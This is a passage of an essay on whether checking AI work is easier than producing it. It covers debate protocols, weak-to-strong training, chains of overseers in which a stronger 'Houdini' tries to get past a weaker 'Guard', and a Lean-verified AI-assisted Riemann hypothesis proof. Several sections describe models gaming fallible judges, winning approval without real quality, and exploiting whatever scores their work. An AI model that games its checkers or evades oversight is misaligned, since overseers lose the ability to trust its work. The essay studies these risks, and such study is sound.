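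Computer scientists study a general version of this contrast. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a polynomial method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial, needs about 10³⁰. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P equals NP, then every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

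With a proof assistant, checking a proof can be easier than finding one. Mathematicians may search for a proof for centuries, but once somebody has written it in Lean, a computer can check it even if nobody understands it.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. A user can quickly see whether the photos load, but could look at the site every day for a year without noticing that strangers can read private messages.

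### Where checking may be harder

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects to using P and NP to argue that checking is easier than solving in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the belief that P and NP differ implies only that checking is often easier than solving for problems of that kind.

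His counterexample is about computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

Several readers replied that a checker doesn't have to deal with every possible program. If someone hands in a program that nobody can follow, the checker can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. This is a sensible rule for checking AI's work too, but people who reject everything they cannot follow will also reject some good ideas that nobody knows how to simplify.

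A safety argument is hard to check because it is a claim about every situation that could arise. Even a thousand failed break-ins, for example, don't prove that software is secure, though one success would prove that it isn't. Wentworth thinks it is easier to write secure software than to check that someone else's is secure. A programmer can stick to methods she understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever the other programmer did.

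A strategy has to work against whatever the opponent does. If the opponent has ten options at each of six turns, a full check has to cover a million sequences of moves, and real opponents also have options that nobody listed.

A theory that can't be tested is even harder to check. Two accounts of how life began might both fit everything geologists have found, and the rocks containing the evidence to decide between them may have melted billions of years ago. Careful reading can reveal a contradiction in one of the accounts, but if neither contains one, reading can't show which is true.

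Sometimes people cannot say what a right answer would be. Wentworth's example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He could not check a mathematical proof that he should buy a particular one, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to know whether the proof describes them correctly.

### The dispute over handing research to AI

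Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who have both led safety teams at OpenAI, think that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. They therefore hope AI can do much of the research needed to make more advanced AI safe. Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that people can't reliably judge such research, so AI could produce research that looks good but fails when it matters.

In reply to Wentworth's post, Christiano argued that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Leike has similarly argued that people can compare two phones without being able to build either.

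Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion from consumer products. When he researches an object in his house in depth, he usually finds faults that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them, and he expects the same of research that people delegate to AI. One reader who looked into popular products mostly found clever design choices instead, though both were reporting only impressions.

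Wentworth also says that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If reviewers were executed for missing one, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. Christiano's answer seems right for work that people can correct later, but it is much less reassuring for a plan that could kill millions of people the first time it goes wrong.

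Christiano's best argument is that people will have AI to help them check ideas. He accepts that finding a flaw can be very hard, because an attacker can hide it in one place while a defender has to look everywhere, but he argues that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. So people could have one AI system search another's work for flaws, and would only have to judge the flaws it reported.

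Wentworth replied that people would not notice flaws that are too hard to recognise, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. He asked for harder examples. Wentworth suggested the unreliability of juries, but as another reader pointed out, jurors who can follow the lawyers' arguments may still get a case wrong because they misunderstand or ignore the rules.

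Christiano has the stronger argument in the exchange when it comes to software, where someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. The exchange does not settle the case of the engineered microbe, because a critic who predicted harm in 80 years could not demonstrate it. Another reader pointed out that fixing many flaws does not show that none are left.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that if developers reward a model for proposals that people approve of, and people cannot tell which proposals are good, then a more capable model will be better at winning approval without being better at the task. He also points out that AI safety experts have disagreed for years about which approaches are any good. The optimists reply that judges need only be right more often than chance, and that a model could learn most of its skill on tasks with known answers before attempting harder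 ones. How much this helps depends on how bad the judges are and how strongly training pushes the model to exploit their mistakes. Researchers have now measured both.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is the most developed version of Christiano's idea. He and two other researchers proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and one of their examples is counting prime numbers. A small version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and a judge who cannot count the primes but can check a single number. Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

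1. The judge asks Alice to split her total. She says that there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, where there are really two.
2. Bob challenges the second half. Alice says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and that there are two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges the numbers from 13 to 16. Alice says that there is one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice has to name a prime, and chooses 15.
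5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong, so Bob always has something to challenge. If her total is right, she can split it truthfully every time, and Bob cannot win. With a billion numbers, the debate needs only about 30 splits, and the judge has to check just one number.

*AI safety via debate* describes how much debate adds to a judge's abilities. A judge who works alone in polynomial time can answer questions in P. With one adviser who supplies evidence, the judge can answer questions in NP. With a debate whose length is polynomial in the size of the question, and debaters who play perfectly, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns,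 so in principle debate could let a weak judge check a strategy against all possible replies.

Perfect play might need an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with debates that an honest side can win using limited computing time. The human judge's time is also limited, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge does not have to read the whole debate. For any question that such a debate can settle, the number of places the judge has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so squaring the size would double the number of places.

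These results assume that every dispute ends in a question the judge can answer correctly, such as whether 15 is prime. The theorems can't guarantee that a dispute about the microbe will end that way.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could win only because he knew which part of Alice's claim was false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses factoring to show how a debater can lack this knowledge. Suppose Alice claims that the number from before, the product of two different 1,000-digit primes, is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false. A fast test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, so he can't tell which statement is false, and Alice may not know either.

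In this case the judge could run the fast test. A medical argument with 1,000 steps might have no such shortcut. If the judge accepts such arguments whenever nobody can find a flaw, some false ones will get through, but rejecting them all would exclude sound ones too.

In the proposed repair, Bob gives each statement a probability instead of having to find the false one. He knows that one of the 1,000 is false but not which, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice then has to pick a statement for which his probability is wrong. She knows no more than he does about where the factor is, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her. If she breaks one of the statements into 1,000 smaller ones and hides the flaw again, Bob's probability will be off by at most one in a million.

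The repair works less well for honest arguments that depend on every step. Bob could give each of 1,000 true steps a 99.9% chance of being true, which would give the conclusion only about a 37% chance if the steps were independent. To defend the conclusion, Alice would have to show that the steps deserve more than 99.9% confidence, and nobody could do that for many real subjects.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

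A weak judge might also be useful as a teacher, if the student ends up better than the teacher. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human judge. They hoped that a strong model would already understand the task well and would use the small model's answers mainly to learn which task to do. It should then disagree with the small model's wrong answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after learning from a model at about the level of GPT-2, with a training method that encouraged such disagreement.

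Whether a student can outperform its teacher depends on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If a teacher mislabels one X-ray in five at random, a good student can learn to ignore the errors because they form no pattern. But if the teacher calls every case of one disease by the name of another, the student will probably learn to do the same. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model, which acts as the teacher, and from what the training rewards. It also warns that a strong model trained for too long starts to copy its teacher's mistakes.

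Anthropic's nine copies of Claude were working on the same problem when they scored 0.97. In both experiments, the researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how well the student did. If nobody could check an idea, the researchers would see the student disagree with its teacher but would not know which was right.

### Chains of overseers

People might be able to oversee the strongest system indirectly, by checking a system slightly stronger than themselves, using it to check the next, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats each step as a game between a Guard, the weaker overseer, and a Houdini, the stronger system trying to get past it. The study gives each player a chess-style rating and uses games between models to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap between the two ratings.

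The whole chain works only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Four steps with an 85% chance each would all succeed about 52% of the time. Smaller steps are easier to win, but more of them are needed, so the study calculates the number of steps that gives the best overall chance. With a total gap of 400 rating points, it estimates that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% in a wargame. All four rates fell as the gap grew.

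These estimates come from simple games, and a real developer could use several kinds of checks at once. But even the best figure is close to 50%, and the code game is similar to a job that companies already want AI overseers to do.

### What an imperfect checker costs

A loop with a fallible judge gets only part of the possible improvement, and so does anyone who generates many ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how the loss depends on how closely the score tracks quality. They measure quality and score in standard deviations from the average and let r be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one. If both follow bell curves,

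expected gain from the best of N = r × the gain with a perfect checker

The proof treats an idea's quality as r times its score plus a random part that is independent of the score and averages zero. Choosing the idea with the highest score doesn't change that average, so the chosen idea's expected quality is r times its score.

For example, a laboratory has 100 battery designs whose quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The best will usually be around 75. On average, a checker with r = 0.5 will choose a design with a quality of about 63, and a checker with r = 0.2 will choose one with a quality of 55. Adding more designs improves the choice, but very slowly. A checker with r = 0.5 would need roughly 2,800 designs to do as well as a perfect checker with 16.

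Reddy and Karmakar ran a simulation with 20,000 trials for each combination of r and N, and the results were within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula's predictions. With r = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the checker got 50.2% of the gain a perfect checker would have gotten.

In the simulation, the checker's mistakes were random. Real checkers do worse when their mistakes follow a pattern, because a large enough search will find ideas that fit the pattern. To study this, Reddy and Karmakar had a checker score short computer programs by the instructions they contained, without running them. A program picked at random gave the right output in 8% of cases. Running 2,048 programs and choosing the best raised this to 83%. When they chose by the checker's score instead, the result improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, while the scores of the chosen programs kept rising.

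In a larger test with about ten billion possible programs, a weak checker's results levelled off instead of collapsing. Its r was about 0.5, but with 4,096 candidates the programs it chose were only 32% as good as a perfect checker's choices. A stronger checker's results kept improving throughout.

Language models had a milder version of the same problem when they judged real code without running it. With 2 candidates, the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, made choices that were 84% as good as a perfect checker's. With 32 candidates, this fell to 73%. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be chance.

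So pressure on a bad judge can make things worse, as Yudkowsky says, but the optimists are right that a better judge can withstand much more of it. The experiments also show that a judge can be wrong without anyone trying to fool it. When Reddy and Karmakar asked a model to write code that looked right but was subtly wrong, most of the code worked. But among 32 honest attempts at a problem, the weaker judge overrated the worst case by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

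### Judging research ideas by reading them

Research ideas have no automatic test, so people usually judge them by reading. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from people and from AI. Forty-nine specialists in language technology wrote one idea each, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in the same style. Then 79 specialists rated them without knowing where they came from.

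Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than people's ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, but they did not agree with one another very well. When the researchers used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time. The best AI judge agreed with the human ratings 53.3% of the time.

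Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as read | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as read | Human ideas, carried out |
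|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up slightly behind, though with only 43 projects this could be chance. The larger fall in their scores was unlikely to be due to chance.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before seeing results, many reviewers assumed that a method would work and considered how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high costs and methods that did no better than simple ones. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

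The correlations between an idea's score before and after somebody carried it out best show how well people can judge ideas by reading them. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for people's. For excitement, it was −0.32 for the AI's ideas, so the ones that sounded more exciting tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out. If 0.17 were the true correlation for effectiveness, choosing the best of many AI ideas by reading them would get about a sixth of the possible gain.

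The true correlation could easily be higher than 0.17, because a sample of 24 ideas is compatible with anything from slightly negative to about 0.5. The scores after the experiments were also only opinions, and the AI system had already discarded its weaker ideas, both of which lower the correlation. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and they came from a model that is now old. But the study tested the human readers as well as the model, and a newer model doesn't make those readers better at telling which ideas will work.

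Writing an idea took a specialist five and a half hours on average. Reading and rating one took about half an hour, and carrying one out took 103 hours. In this field, then, people learned very little from rating an idea. They learned more by carrying it out, but that took almost 20 times as long as coming up with it.

### When a model is the better judge

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked specialists the simpler question of which of two published research ideas had worked better. Five specialists voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Ideas with complicated mathematics often misled them.

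The researchers had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models without the training did no better than chance. The trained system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas from the Stanford study. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion weights, to make the same kind of prediction.

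This helps people decide which experiments to run first. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust a single idea, because the system is wrong about a quarter to a third of the time and the specialists can't tell when.

Other evidence suggests that checking is easier for models than producing, at least for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise the right cure before they could name it, and as they learned other things, they lost the ability to name it sooner than the ability to recognise it. But when the researchers trained them on a new cure in place of the old one, the models named the new one and accepted both as correct. A model that checks research against what it has learned could therefore approve a claim that later work has overturned.

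If people rely on one model to check another, the two may also miss the same errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that this creates false confidence. They expect people's capacity to check work to become the main limit on how much the economy gains from AI, and think companies will often find it profitable to use AI's work unchecked.

Research may be heading the same way. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Reviewing them as thoroughly as the Stanford team reviewed its finished projects, with about four reviewers each spending about 50 minutes per paper, would take around 370 hours of expert time. Developers of research systems give reviewers little help. Of the 24 systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examines, only nine come with a stated method for checking that a result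 is new, and only nine with the records needed to repeat a run.

Nobody can test every idea, so it matters which ones people choose. Reddy and Karmakar improved a checker by running some of the programs in their larger artificial set and retraining the checker on the results. Running 300 programs that the checker already rated highly helped more than running 3,000 at random, because the highly rated ones exposed the mistakes that affected which programs it selected. The advantage disappeared with code that people had written, where the checker was so weak that the programs it rated highly were no more informative than any others.

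## Whether people can come to understand what they cannot at first follow

People don't have to settle everything about an idea when they first see it. If experts could work it out in a few years, others can wait before acting on it, or act on it cautiously in the meantime. It is much worse if the idea will stay out of reach however long people study it. Mathematics has a new example to consider in the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have known to be true since November 2026 without knowing why.

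### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

The zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and for larger numbers the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

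On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his note. The note's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

The argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used on a similar problem in finite number systems. In its simplest form, Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. You construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each of those zeros counting M times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most D/M solutions. If D is 1,000 and M is 10, there are at most 100.

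Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a full setting that resembled it. Claude then suggested how long a chain of theta lifts to use in place of repeated zeros. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or about a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge thought this was the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

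Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader. Claude had also drafted a version in ordinary language, of more than 250,000 pages. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge called this draft unreadable "slop". He did not publish it, and he said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

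### What kind of system found it

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together, so it is not an example of a model alone getting ahead of people. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months going back and forth with Claude. They also had Lean to check their steps. By contrast, OpenAI got most of the results it released in October from a single prompt each.

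They must also have stored a great deal. Even at ten tokens a line, the proof's 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, which is 170 times the size of a million-token context window. No single session could have held the whole proof, so finished pieces had to go into files for later sessions to use.

This fits the view that notes, tools and repeated work are enough, at least with an expert to guide them. But Alpöge and Anthropic do not appear to have described what memory Claude had, how many copies worked at once, or whether anyone retrained the model during those six weeks. If its weights did change, Byrnes could cite the case as evidence for his view.

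He could also ask whether the proof contains new concepts or only new combinations of old ones. Quanta quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which sounds like combination on a very large scale, but Alpöge describes some of the ideas as new. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it will give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere.

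### What the certificate covers

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. They used four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog Xena nine days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement for the library more than a year before, so nobody could have tailored it to suit this proof.
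2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a lookalike. If someone had quietly redefined the zeta function so that it had no awkward zeros, the theorem would be easy and worthless. Two independent tools confirmed that the statements match.
4. Every step has to follow. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core that checks proofs, accepted all the steps. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they can't accept a false one.

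There were reasons for going this far. Xena notes that Lean had recently had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through, and that AI systems sometimes exploit whatever scores their work. Code can also prove less than people assume. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard wrote that OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a question open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

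A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that this had happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A reader who trusted the written argument because "Lean checked it" would have been mistaken, since Lean had checked a different proof. Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it has no written argument.

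People can therefore be about as sure of the Riemann hypothesis as of anything in mathematics, and they can use it straight away. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true. Those results now hold unconditionally.

The certificate does not explain anything, though. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard, via The Register, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

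### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have argued about this sort of proof since the 1970s. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that every map contains at least one of almost 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. A computer took more than a thousand hours to do the second part.

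In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result meant changing what "proof" means. He thought a proof should be convincing, expressible in formal logic, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole of it and check each step. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of what amounted to an experiment.

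Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one genius, Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the usual way, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The others have never known him to be wrong, so they write "Simon says" where a proof would go. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

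The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. On this view, surveying is one good way to find out whether something is a proof, and using a reliable machine is another. This seems right to me as a point about checking, and later work has strengthened it. Georges Gonthier checked the whole four-colour proof with a proof assistant in 2005, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-colour theorem among famous theorems that now have formal proofs.

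People understand less of the Riemann proof than they did of the four-colour proof. Appel and Haken could explain their whole strategy, and only the case-checking was more than people could do. Alpöge can outline his proof, but large parts of the strategy are still obscure, even to him.

### The work of explaining it

Alpöge and his collaborators announced two other AI-assisted results on the same day, both about the equations of fluid flow. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed all three in order of how well people had "digested" them. One came with a proof written for people to read, another came with a rough paper with a clear general strategy, and the Riemann proof was last. Tao expected the digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask a human author.

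On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter rewrite of the proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all of them accepted it.

One person reading a line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 142 years for the original, two and a half years for the readable edition, and about eight months for the compact one. So within five days the proof had become short enough for a determined person to read in full. Reading every line still wouldn't be enough to understand why the theorem is true, just as reading a program's machine code isn't enough to understand what the program is for.

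Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the original proof, with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. A number theorist can therefore see which statements the proof depends on, but not yet why all of them are true.

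McBurnett lists several other efforts. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude drafting, produced a 73-page account that marks the steps taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof with links to the code. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems. People working with AI thus built on a proof that nobody could yet explain, whereas people usually understand an idea before they build on it.

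AI did much of the drafting in all these projects, which creates a new risk that a clear explanation won't match the proof, as happened with Navier–Stokes. Readers can guard against this by having each step of the explanation put into Lean as well, but they still have to judge whether it explains anything.

Long proofs sometimes become short ones. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same thing in six pages. Alpöge expects his own proof to shrink too. But not every proof becomes short enough to check by hand. In the 1990s mathematicians cut the list of arrangements in the proof of the four-colour theorem to 633, and they still needed a computer to check them.

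### Whether a certified proof is enough

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that AI has really solved these problems. In *After Math* (2026), about the Navier–Stokes result, they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives experts ideas they can grasp, share and use. They think a genuine proof has to be both. In the past, logical proofs were nearly always intelligible too, because nobody could construct a very complicated one without first seeing roughly why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

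De Toffoli and Duede make the same case about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proof is special because you can, in principle, check it yourself and don't have to take anyone's word for it. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on Alpöge's code, so nobody has to take his word or Claude's. But they do have to trust the checkers, much as the Martians trusted Simon.

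In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. He thinks the most valuable step is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have always given it for solving an open problem.

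Tao (2026) also warned, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, that a mainly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well without the theorem, so most of its value lay in what people would learn by working towards it. If people have less reason to do that work once the answer is out, they may never learn those things.

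Others put certainty first. Hales wants mathematics to be consistent and reliable enough for science and civilization to depend on. He has a personal reason to care, because referees spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and still could not certify all of it. So he led a project to formalize the proof.

A failed rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports him. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents put it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to depend on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. People could read Masullo's proof, whereas nobody has read all of the successful one.

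The two sides mostly want different things from a proof. A bank that relies on a theorem about primes needs to know that it is true, and a certificate is enough for that. A mathematician who wants to prove the next theorem needs the ideas in the proof. Certainty would also be enough for someone deciding whether to act on an AI's plan, but few plans come with anything like a Lean certificate, so understanding the plan may be the best check available.

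### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Mathematicians have had only two weeks to study the Riemann proof, but chess players have had superhuman programs for decades. Researchers have tested whether players can learn something from one of these programs that people didn't already know.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. They first had to find its ideas, which exist only as patterns in the numbers the network computes for each position. In many positions, AlphaZero's search had found a very good line of play and a clearly worse one. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers that satisfied

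v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ is the list of numbers for a position in the better line, z⁻ is the list for the matching position in the worse line, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They preferred directions that used as few of the numbers as possible. Such a direction measures something that the good lines have more of, although nobody has a name for it.

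They then discarded most of the candidate ideas. An idea had to be teachable, so they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether this version then chose better moves in new positions. The idea also had to be new, so they dropped any that patterns in human games could explain about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters took part. Working without help, each first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining ideas. They then studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried to solve new ones. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

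| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved. They had only examples to study, because the researchers could not put the ideas into words. But each player worked through only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles.

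A more important limitation is that the grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker network had already learned from examples. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new ideas, but it can't show what share of them, because the discarded ideas might include the ones that people could never learn.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

A larger study followed a whole profession as it gained access to superhuman play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gave a 54% chance and the player's gave 51%, the player had lost three percentage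 points.

By this measure, professional play barely improved for decades, then got markedly better after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier, and their new moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of the players' improvement came from moves that differed from the program's choice, which suggests that players had learned something more general than memorised moves. The other 40% came from moves they could have copied from programs. Copying would raise their scores without any understanding, because a program did the scoring.

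Go players had very good conditions for learning. Strong Go programs became freely available, so a player who didn't see why a move was good could try a different reply and see how the program's estimate of who was winning changed, thousands of times if necessary. Every game also ended with a clear winner. Someone trying to understand why an AI recommends a new drug can ask follow-up questions just as easily, but can't find out as quickly whether the answers are right.

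Go players who learned from the programs became better than any earlier generation, but the programs remained far stronger. People may learn a good deal from a superhuman system and still be unable to check its best moves.

### Are some ideas closed to human minds?

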